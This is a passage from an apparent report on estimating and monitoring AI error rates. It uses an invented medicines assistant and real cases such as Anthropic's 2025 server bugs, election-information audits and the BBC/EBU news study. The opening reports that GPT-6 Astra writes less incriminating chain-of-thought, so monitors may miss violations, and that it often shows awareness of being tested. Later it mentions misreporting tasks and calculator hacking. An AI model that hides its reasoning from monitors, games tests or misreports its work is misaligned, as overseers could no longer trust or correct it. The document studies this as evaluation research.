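However, the rate may have fallen because the monitor missed more of GPT-6 Astra's violations. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating reasoning. Missed violations would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught GPT-6 Astra's serious violations less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting stored data, and OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor would catch many highly destructive actions even without seeing the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle deception.

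GPT-6 Astra's greater awareness of tests is another reason for caution. It voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks. Only 0.76% of the reasoning in the original tasks showed such awareness, though that reasoning came from several different models. If GPT-6 Astra behaved well in the 9.6% of tasks only because it was suspicious, and would otherwise have misbehaved there as often as in the rest, it would have received about 38 serious flags without that suspicion instead of 34. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model.

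Neither calculation covers suspicions that the model didn't write down. OpenAI considers the realism test more informative on this point. The judge in that test picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated continuation over the original 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was nearly but not fully convincing. Reasoning about grading and monitoring was about as common in the simulation as in real use, which is also evidence of realism.

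Purpose-built tests have a bigger problem, which is that models can recognise them as tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put GPT-6 Astra through six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

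The coding comparison is fairly good evidence that GPT-6 Astra does fewer seriously objectionable things than GPT-5.6 Sol on the kind of work OpenAI's staff give it. The 0.063% figure is weaker evidence of how often outside customers will encounter such behaviour, because their tasks, permissions and instructions differ. OpenAI presents the results mainly as information about its internal use.

### A forecast for the medicines assistant

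The company in the invented example has graded both versions of its assistant on the same 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from recent conversations. The new version made errors in 45 replies, so the company forecasts an error rate of 1.5%, or 150,000 bad replies a week instead of 200,000. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 2.0%, but it accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were drawn.

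The company can check its simulation before the release by running the old version in it, since it knows roughly how often that version makes errors in production. The old version made errors in 2.0% of the simulated replies, the same rate the pharmacists had found in real traffic. If the simulated rate had been 3%, the company could have multiplied the new version's simulated rate by two-thirds, assuming that the simulation exaggerated both versions' error rates by the same factor.

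A forecast based on past messages can't account for kinds of messages that users couldn't send before the release. Suppose the new version also accepts photographs of prescriptions, which make up a tenth of all messages after the release, and the assistant gets 6% of them wrong. Even if the forecast of 1.5% for typed messages was exactly right, the overall error rate would be 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.95%, almost the same as before the release. The company therefore records separate forecasts for typed messages and for each kind of error, and asks the pharmacists to test photographs separately before the release.

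## Monitoring error rates after release

The medicines company now releases the new version of its assistant, which accepts photographs of prescriptions. The company's forecasts for typed messages and photographs imply an overall error rate of about 2%. The real rate may be higher in the first week, or may rise months later because an engineer changes a server setting or users start asking harder questions. The company therefore keeps measuring the error rate of the live system, using several methods because each misses some errors.

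### What each method can reveal

| Method | Good at revealing | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily random sample of replies | A change in the overall error rate, whatever the cause | Rare errors, and faults in a small share of traffic |
| Fixed test prompts sent to the live servers | Faults in servers and software | Changes in what users ask |
| Release to a small group first | Serious faults in a new version, before most users meet them | Rare errors, and faults that appear only under full load or after a later change |
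| Random assignment of users to two versions | Differences between the versions | Faults that both versions share |
| User reports | Problems that nobody thought to measure | Errors that users don't notice |

For the random sample, pharmacists grade 500 replies a day, which takes about 17 hours of their time. They apply the same written standard as before the release so the company can compare the results with its forecast.

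The company also sends the assistant 200 questions every hour, through the same servers that users reach, and a program checks the answers. The questions never change, so a lasting rise in failures must come from the system. The company picks questions that the assistant almost always answers correctly, so any failure is unusual enough to investigate.

Releasing the new version to a small group first limits the damage if the forecast was wrong. Suppose the new version actually fails 4% of the time. If 1% of users have it for a week, they receive about 4,000 bad replies, compared with 400,000 in a full release. By grading 500 of the group's replies a day, the pharmacists can detect the problem as quickly as they would after releasing to everyone. But an error that occurs once in a million replies would probably not appear among the group's 100,000.

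Comparing this month's error rate with last month's can mislead, because a flu outbreak might have changed the questions users ask. If the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version over the same weeks, both versions receive the same mix of questions. It should assign each user to one version, rather than assigning each message separately, so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a conversation. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point requires grading about 10,800 replies from each version, or six weeks of the pharmacists' daily checks.

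User reports give a poor estimate of the error rate because the users who complain are not typical. These reports can still be the earliest warning of a problem, as they were in two incidents at Anthropic.

### An alarm rule for the medicines assistant

At an error rate of 2%, the daily sample of 500 should contain about 10 errors, but chance alone will produce 6 on some days and 15 on others. The company needs to decide beforehand how many errors should trigger an investigation.

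A conventional test at the 5% level would raise an alarm at 16 errors or more, which happens on 4.7% of days when the true rate is 2%. The 5% applies to a single test, but the company runs one every day, so it has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days. Engineers who investigate 17 false alarms a year will probably start to ignore the alarms.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms at a true rate of 2% | Average wait if the rate rises to 3% | Average wait if the rate rises to 4% |
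|---|---|---|---|
| 16 errors in a day | One every 21 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 20 errors in a day | One every 320 days | 8 days | 2 days |

The company chooses 20. Under this rule, a small rise to 2.5% would go unnoticed for more than a month on average, so the company adds a weekly rule. A week's 3,500 graded replies should contain about 70 errors, and 90 or more trigger an alarm. Each week, the total has a 94% chance of reaching 90 if the error rate rises to 3%, and a 41% chance if it rises to 2.5%. Together, the two rules produce fewer than two false alarms a year.

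After an alarm, a second pharmacist regrades the errors and the team draws a new sample, which will usually look normal if the alarm was due to chance. The team also breaks the errors down by type of message, server and software version. Severe errors need a separate rule, because a few of them would hardly change the total. The team investigates immediately after a single level 3 error, the kind that could cause lasting injury or death.

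### Intervals that stay valid at every look

The same problem arises when a company adds each day's results to a running total and recalculates the confidence interval. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable at one moment chosen in advance, but checking it continuously makes it more likely to be wrong at least once.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of graded tasks and recalculated the interval after every task, up to 3,000 tasks per stream. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate after every task in only 53.5% of the streams. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals built so that, with at least 95% probability, every one of them contains the true rate. All of its intervals contained the true rate in 99.5% of the streams.

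The method works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the assistant's error rate is above 2%. Every error multiplies the gambler's money by 1.98, and every sound reply multiplies it by 0.98. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the game is fair, because

0.02 × 1.98 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1

In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. If the gambler reaches $20, the company can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the error rate is 2% or less, no matter how often it has checked the results.

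If the gambler starts with $1 and the alarm is set at $20, a day with 20 errors in 500 replies would leave the gambler with about $53, enough to trigger the alarm. A day with 15 errors, a rate of 3%, would leave $1.57, so the alarm would take about a week if that rate held steady. A normal day with 10 errors would leave 5 cents.

A statistician builds a confidence sequence by repeating this game for every possible error rate, with bets that the true rate is higher and bets that it is lower. At any moment, the interval contains the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. Ameur and colleagues also average over several bet sizes, because the best size depends on the unknown true rate.

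Confidence sequences gave wider intervals on average than ordinary methods at the final look. Their guarantee requires a stable error rate and independently drawn tasks, so it doesn't hold if engineers update the system partway through. They can also be slow to detect a sudden fault, because after a month of normal days the gambler has almost nothing left and would need a long run of errors to recover. The company could restart the game with $1 every Monday, which would allow at most one false alarm in 20 weeks on average. Confidence sequences are probably more useful for a decision with a clear start, such as whether to extend a new version from 1% of users to everyone, than for watching a system indefinitely.

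### Anthropic's server bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic described its findings in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Began August 5, fix deployed September 4 | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations |
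| Corrupted text | August 25 to September 2 | Unsuitable tokens became likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
| Dropped tokens | Began August 25 or 26, rolled back September 4 to 12 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. That share can exceed 16% because each person sends many messages. Some users were affected much more than others because a wrong server that handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. The error affected few requests made through other companies' clouds, with a peak of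 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

The dropped tokens came from a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come and go when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, but never reproduced it in Sonnet 4.

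Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it released changes to small groups first. It concedes that "we relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

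Such a fault is hard to see in an overall error rate. Suppose the invented company sent 0.8% of its medicines assistant's messages to a faulty server, where the error rate was 10% instead of 2%. The overall rate would rise to only 2.06%, and the pharmacists would need to grade about 375,000 replies to detect the change reliably. Even if 16% of messages were misrouted for a whole day, the daily sample would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing at least 20 errors.

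The fixed questions would do better. Of the 4,800 that the company sends each day, about 38 would reach the faulty server and about four would fail, when normally almost none do. This works only if each question starts a new conversation, because sticky routing could keep a test program that reused one session on a healthy server for weeks. The company could also have its pharmacists grade 100 replies from each group of servers. They would find about 10 errors in the faulty group's replies and about two in each of the other groups'.

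Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working setups from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It published the share of requests that were misrouted, but not how much more often those requests produced bad answers, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Claude's error rate rose.

### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Users complained about Claude Code for six weeks in spring 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three overlapping causes, this time all in the software around the model.

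On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its earlier tests, the medium setting was slightly less intelligent but much faster. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. Anthropic restored the high setting on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic engineers shipped a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trials by the company's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers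 took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested this internally for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed one line of the instructions at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

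A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points, and the old and new instructions give different results on a tenth of tasks, a paired test would need about 860 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The drop also appeared in only one of the broader evaluations, so running more tasks from the original set might not have revealed it.

The two incidents required different tests. In 2025 the faults were in the servers, so evaluations had to run on the servers that users reached. In 2026 the servers worked normally, and test prompts sent directly to the model would have revealed none of the three problems. To find them, evaluators would have had to use the released program with its default settings and leave some sessions idle for an hour. Random assignment would probably have helped too, because it measures the effect of a change on users' real work. To detect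 the deleted reasoning this way, evaluators would have had to compare idle sessions separately, since the other sessions would have diluted the effect.

Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the tool's instructions. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will reach users gradually, after a trial period. Anthropic says specific reports from users helped it find the causes of both incidents.

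### Variation while a model is in use

Error rates can also change a good deal without a known fault. Williams and colleagues compared changes in the weekly rates of misbehaviour during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the changes from one model to the next. For the median category, the rate varied by a larger factor during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

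The weekly rates could have varied even if the models themselves were stable. OpenAI updated the models' instructions and made other adjustments during each deployment, and the analysis can't separate the effects of those changes from shifts in what users asked. Chance probably contributed too, although Williams and colleagues left out weeks with less than half the usual sample. Their roughly 200,000 GPT-5 conversations cover about 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a typical week has fewer than 15,000 conversations, and a failure as rare as GPT-5's unsafe self-harm replies, at 5.6 per 100,000, would appear less than once a week on average. Its measured rate could go from zero to double the average by chance.

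Given this finding, the medicines company has reason not to treat 2% as a permanent baseline. If the rate varies seasonally between 1.7% and 2.4%, an alarm rule that allows only for sampling error will produce more false alarms than the calculation predicts. The company can widen the thresholds once it has a few months of data. But if it keeps resetting the baseline to the latest month's rate, a slow decline might never trigger an alarm.

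### Obstacles that practitioners report

NIST's report AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) lists difficulties in monitoring AI systems, drawn from 87 papers and three workshops. More than 200 people attended the workshops, which took place in April and May 2025, before either Anthropic incident. One participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked how to set a baseline and how far a system should depart from it before someone acts.

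Measuring errors requires correct answers to compare outputs with, but in live use these often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. The medicines company has leaflets and pharmacists, but even a pharmacist can't judge some doses without knowing how well the user's kidneys work. Participants also described logs scattered across many machines, which would make it hard to trace a bad reply to a particular server. Privacy is another problem, because the detailed records that help engineers find faults may also identify users.

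Human review is expensive, and reviewers may not keep up as a system gains users. Some participants doubted that companies have enough reason to pay for monitoring unless customers ask for it. Pop-up surveys are cheaper, but one participant warned that people ignore them or respond only when they are unhappy.

The NIST report records what practitioners and researchers said but does not measure how common or serious each obstacle is. Anthropic's experience supports at least two of its points. Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation, and in both incidents the company struggled to tell a real decline from normal variation in feedback.

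### Monitoring duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment and some built into regulated products. The current text of *Article 72*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must follow a written monitoring plan. The article does not set a maximum error rate, a sample size or a schedule. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan.

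In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter and applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

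Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, therefore treats the monitoring duty as already in force for some Annex I products. That reading fits the wording, but the duty requires little in practice yet, because providers would be checking compliance with requirements that don't apply until later. Those requirements would apply to the medicines assistant from August 2028 if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. If it was already on the market by then, they would apply only after a significant change to its design.

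## Measuring error rates from outside the company

A patients' association can ask the medicines assistant anything that a user can, but the company keeps its logs, usage counts and release records to itself. Without the logs, the association can't draw a random sample of replies or find out what people usually ask, and without usage counts it can't convert an error rate into a number of bad replies. If it doesn't know when the company changed the assistant, it may average the results of two different systems. It also can't see what the assistant looked up, so it can't detect a false claim to have checked a leaflet.

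### An audit by the patients' association

The association can still run its own test. It collects 300 questions from its telephone helpline, 200 routine and 100 about drug interactions, and keeps the callers' own words. A pharmacist writes down the answers that the leaflets and the reference book support before anyone puts the questions to the assistant, so that a plausible reply can't influence what counts as correct.

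Volunteers then ask the questions in the ordinary app, with ordinary accounts and default settings, and start a new conversation each time. They repeat every question on three different days. They save the date and time, the type of account, the country, the app version and any model name on the screen with each reply. The pharmacists who grade the replies see none of these details.

The type of account matters because two people may get different answers to the same question. States United's *AI and Elections* reports a test of voting information that used a free ChatGPT account, Google in a private window, and a Google account with a browsing history. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a research project on this variation. The project's leaders thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

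Suppose the pharmacists find errors in 6 of the 600 routine replies (1%) and in 33 of the 300 about interactions (11%). The pooled rate is 4.3%, but the association has to reweight it, as the company did with its dosage sample. If interactions make up a share q of real traffic, the overall error rate is

(1 − q) × 1% + q × 11%

This gives 1.5% if q is 5% and 4% if q is 30%. The company knows q, while the association has to guess.

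The 11% is uncertain too. If a question that fails once fails on every attempt, three runs give the association no more information than one. The 95% interval for interaction questions is then about 6% to 19%.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can use public conversations in place of a company's private logs. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. Outsiders can replay these conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does with its private ones.

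To test how well this works, Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had each of five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply. A grading model checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting forecasts with rates from ChatGPT's production traffic. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

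A forecast of 20 bad replies per 100,000 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2 to 220. Forecasts from WildChat are still useful for telling rare failures from common ones, because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, but they are less useful for choosing between similar models. In tests on three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that these forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average WildChat forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations.

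The method did much worse on the six categories of failure connected with agents' work, such as misreporting finished tasks or lying about tools. Its errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11, a ratio that large probably comes from a few very large misses. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in production.

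Outside graders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, and their errors became about three times as large, presumably because a grader can't detect a model's uncertainty from a confident answer alone.

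Anyone with WildChat and access to a model can calculate these forecasts, but only someone who knows the production rates can tell how far off they are. The factor of 11 comes from OpenAI's private data and applies to OpenAI's chat models. It may not hold for Claude or Gemini, because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran the replayed conversations through the same safety software as its production traffic, which an outsider using a developer interface might not be able to do.

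The researchers tried the method on other companies' models by running 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and having GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This agreement doesn't show that either method predicts misbehaviour rates in production, and both may partly measure general quality. Replacing the grader with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among all 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might favour the same company.

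### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

In October 2026 the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good examined answers about voting from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reported that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by causing someone to miss a deadline. The findings come from its second interim report, *AI Midterms Part 2*.

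Dewey Digital, which ran the test, took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept their exact wording. This avoids the tidy phrasing of many benchmarks, though people may write differently to a chatbot than to a search engine.

Innovating for the Public Good found wrong or outdated facts in a third of Claude's answers about voting, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall 13.9% would then be the error rate for voters who picked a product at random, which most don't do.

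Of the voting questions asked in Spanish, 32% got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An audit that counted only false statements would make the Spanish service look better than it was.

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), the company said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Such an interface lets a program send questions directly to the model, without everything the company adds to its consumer product. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

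The objection is reasonable because an error rate describes the whole system, not only the model. The strength of the reply depends on how many questions the nonprofit asked on the website. If the true error rate was 33% through the developer interface and 25% on the website, a tester would need about 500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking the same questions through both on the same day would reduce that number.

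*AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a similar dispute from 2024. Meta's Llama 2 wrongly told testers that Californians could vote by text message. A Meta spokesperson replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. But public chatbots such as Poe were running on it. Tests through a developer interface may therefore be quite informative about products that other firms build on the same model, even if they are of little use for judging the company's own app.

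A month before the nonprofit's October test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the extremism and disinformation think tank ISD, reported a similar gap between models. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Muse Spark, the lowest of the six models. Two teams using different questions both found Claude well behind ChatGPT's models, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one particular set of questions, though this doesn't settle the argument about interfaces.

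ISD collected 400 responses from each model about voting in ten states. That sample is large enough to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Sonnet 4.6 but too small to rank the bottom four models, which were all between 61% and 66%.

In May, the company Forum AI had tested four chatbots on a broader range of news topics, including elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives two very different failure rates for the election answers:

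| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD, September | Could meaningfully mislead a user and affect their ability to vote | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact about voting | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, May | Contained at least one factual error | 36% |
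| Forum AI, May | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The two Forum AI rates, 36% and 90%, come from the same answers and differ only because of the definition used. The other rows also differ in questions, products and dates, so the table is not evidence of a trend.

None of these rates shows whether voters would have done better without a chatbot, because that requires a comparison group. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) included one. It found that chatbots were less likely than traditional search results to expose users uncritically to false claims, but that the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than traditional results.

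### News answers graded by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 responses.

Journalists rated each response on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. Editorialising meant adding words that implied a view the cited source didn't express. The journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know" for each criterion. A response counted as having a significant issue if it got that rating on at least one criterion.

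By this definition, 45% of responses had a significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page didn't support. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. That 20% is therefore a better starting point for estimating how often the assistants got the news wrong than the more widely quoted 45%.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly with sourcing, while the other three products ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been considerably lower, at about 34%.

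The error rate also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of responses to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The study collected about 90 responses to each of only 30 questions, so it measured performance on those questions much more precisely than on news in general. The broadcasters also began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible. Few users do this, and it probably gave the assistants more opportunities to misattribute claims to a broadcaster.

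The BBC published an earlier round in February 2025. The share of AI responses in the BBC's sample with significant issues fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. The second round switched to the free versions of the assistants, so the drop may not measure improvement in any one product.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A third round had probably not appeared by July 2026, because Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. The companies have released several generations of models since the journalists collected the answers behind those results. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to understand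 how AI systems affect politics.

### Noticing that a provider has changed the system

An error rate measured from outside the company can go out of date without notice, because a provider can change the model, its instructions or its tools without changing the product's name. Some changes are obvious. Around February 2, 2026, during the test by States United, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for some questions and returned only lists of links. When the testers asked the AI why, its answer included reducing hallucinations and making AI search more profitable. That answer is weak evidence of Google's reasons, since a model can generate a plausible explanation without any information about the company's decision.

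Other changes are announced, but a tester could miss the announcement. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported on October 20 that ChatGPT now used official voting data from the organisation Democracy Works. Answers collected on October 5 and October 25 could therefore come from different systems, even if the tester included both in the same monthly average.

Error rates are a slow way to detect an unannounced change. If the medicines assistant's error rate rose from 2% to 3%, the patients' association would need to grade about 3,800 replies from before the change and another 3,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The association can detect many changes sooner by comparing replies for any difference, not just errors.

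Suppose volunteers ask the assistant 200 times in March to name one common painkiller in a single word. It answers "paracetamol" 140 times and "ibuprofen" 60 times. In April the counts are 110 and 90. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. The comparison therefore gives evidence that the assistant changed, even though both answers are correct and no pharmacist had to grade them.

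For longer replies, the volunteers can compare the texts' similarity. Let S(A, B) be the average similarity between a March reply and an April reply, and S(A, A) and S(B, B) the average similarities between two different replies from the same month. They then calculate

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 · S(A, B)

If the system is the same in both months, replies from different months should be about as similar as replies from the same month, so D should be near zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the researchers shuffle the replies into two random groups thousands of times and recalculate D each time. If the real D exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones, the system has probably changed.

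*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a test of this kind to compare 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had released. Eleven of the services produced measurably different outputs. The comparison required running the original model, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do with GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so an outsider can only compare those products' current outputs with their earlier ones.

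A positive result can have several causes. The company may have replaced the model, edited one line of its instructions, or included the volunteers' accounts in an experiment that affects only a few users. If the assistant searches the web, new pages can change its answers even when the system stays the same. The association should therefore spread its queries over several accounts and times of day, and collect two batches in the same week to see how much batches normally differ. After a clear change, it has to repeat the graded test, because the fingerprint shows only that the replies are different, not whether they are worse.

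### Assessors with access inside the company

In late 2026 two companies began giving a few outsiders much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

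OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. A delay matters more for an error rate than for many other findings, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the assessor publishes the rate.

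Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include users' conversations. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited what even its own engineers could read while they looked for the server faults. But an assessor may not need to read conversations to validate a public test. Anthropic's staff could calculate aggregate failure rates from Claude's traffic, and the assessor could check their method. Together they could then compare those rates with forecasts based on WildChat, as OpenAI did for its own models.

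The medicines company could help the patients' association without giving outsiders access, by publishing the share of messages that concern drug interactions. The association could then use that share in its formula and replace the range of 1.5% to 4% with one estimate, subject to the sampling error in its own test.

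## Converting an error rate into a number of affected users

Unlike the patients' association, the medicines company knows how many messages and users it has each week. It can therefore use its error rate to estimate how many bad replies it sends and how many people receive at least one. The number of people is harder to get right because it depends on how the errors are spread among users.

### The two calculations

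If users send N messages in a week and the error rate is p, the expected number of errors is

E = N · p

The company's corrected estimate from its model grader was 1.14%, so 10 million messages produce about 114,000 bad replies.

Some people receive more than one of them. For a user who sends m messages, the chance that every reply is sound is (1 − p)^m, and the chance of at least one error is whatever remains. Adding this up over all users gives the expected number of affected users:

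A = Σ_u [1 − (1 − p)^(m_u)]

Here m_u is the number of messages that user u sends. If all 2 million users send five messages each, each user has a 5.6% chance of getting at least one bad reply, and about 111,000 people are affected. This is slightly fewer than the 114,000 bad replies because about 2,500 users get two or more.

For light users, multiplying the error rate by the number of messages gives nearly the same answer as the formula, but for heavy users it overestimates the chance of an error. For someone who sends 100 messages, this shortcut gives a 114% chance, while the formula gives 68%.

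Both counts rise with the error rate, so the company can convert the two ends of its confidence interval separately. The interval of 0% to 2.4% becomes 0 to 240,000 errors and 0 to 229,000 affected users. The true rate can't be 0%, since the pharmacists have confirmed errors in random samples. The more precise PPI++ estimate of 1.17% has an interval of about 0.4% to 1.9%, which gives roughly 44,000 to 182,000 affected users.

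These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the error rate. The first formula needs no assumption about who receives the errors, but the second, as applied here, assumes that all users are equally active and all replies are equally likely to be wrong.

### When a few people send most of the messages

Some people use chatbots much more than others. The Thai news site posttoday reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, most teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours at a stretch. Suppose that 5% of the medicines assistant's users send 62 messages a week and the rest send two. The total is still 10 million messages, with 114,000 errors.

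| | Users | Messages each | Chance of at least one error | Affected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100,000 | 62 | 50.9% | 51,000 |
| Other users | 1,900,000 | 2 | 2.3% | 43,000 |
| All users | 2,000,000 | 5 on average | 4.7% | 94,000 |

The number of affected users falls from 111,000 to 94,000 because a heavy user who encounters two errors is counted only once. If the error rate is the same for everyone, uneven use can only lower the number of people affected by a given volume of messages.

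Repeated use is also how Anthropic's routing error came to touch about 30% of Claude Code users.

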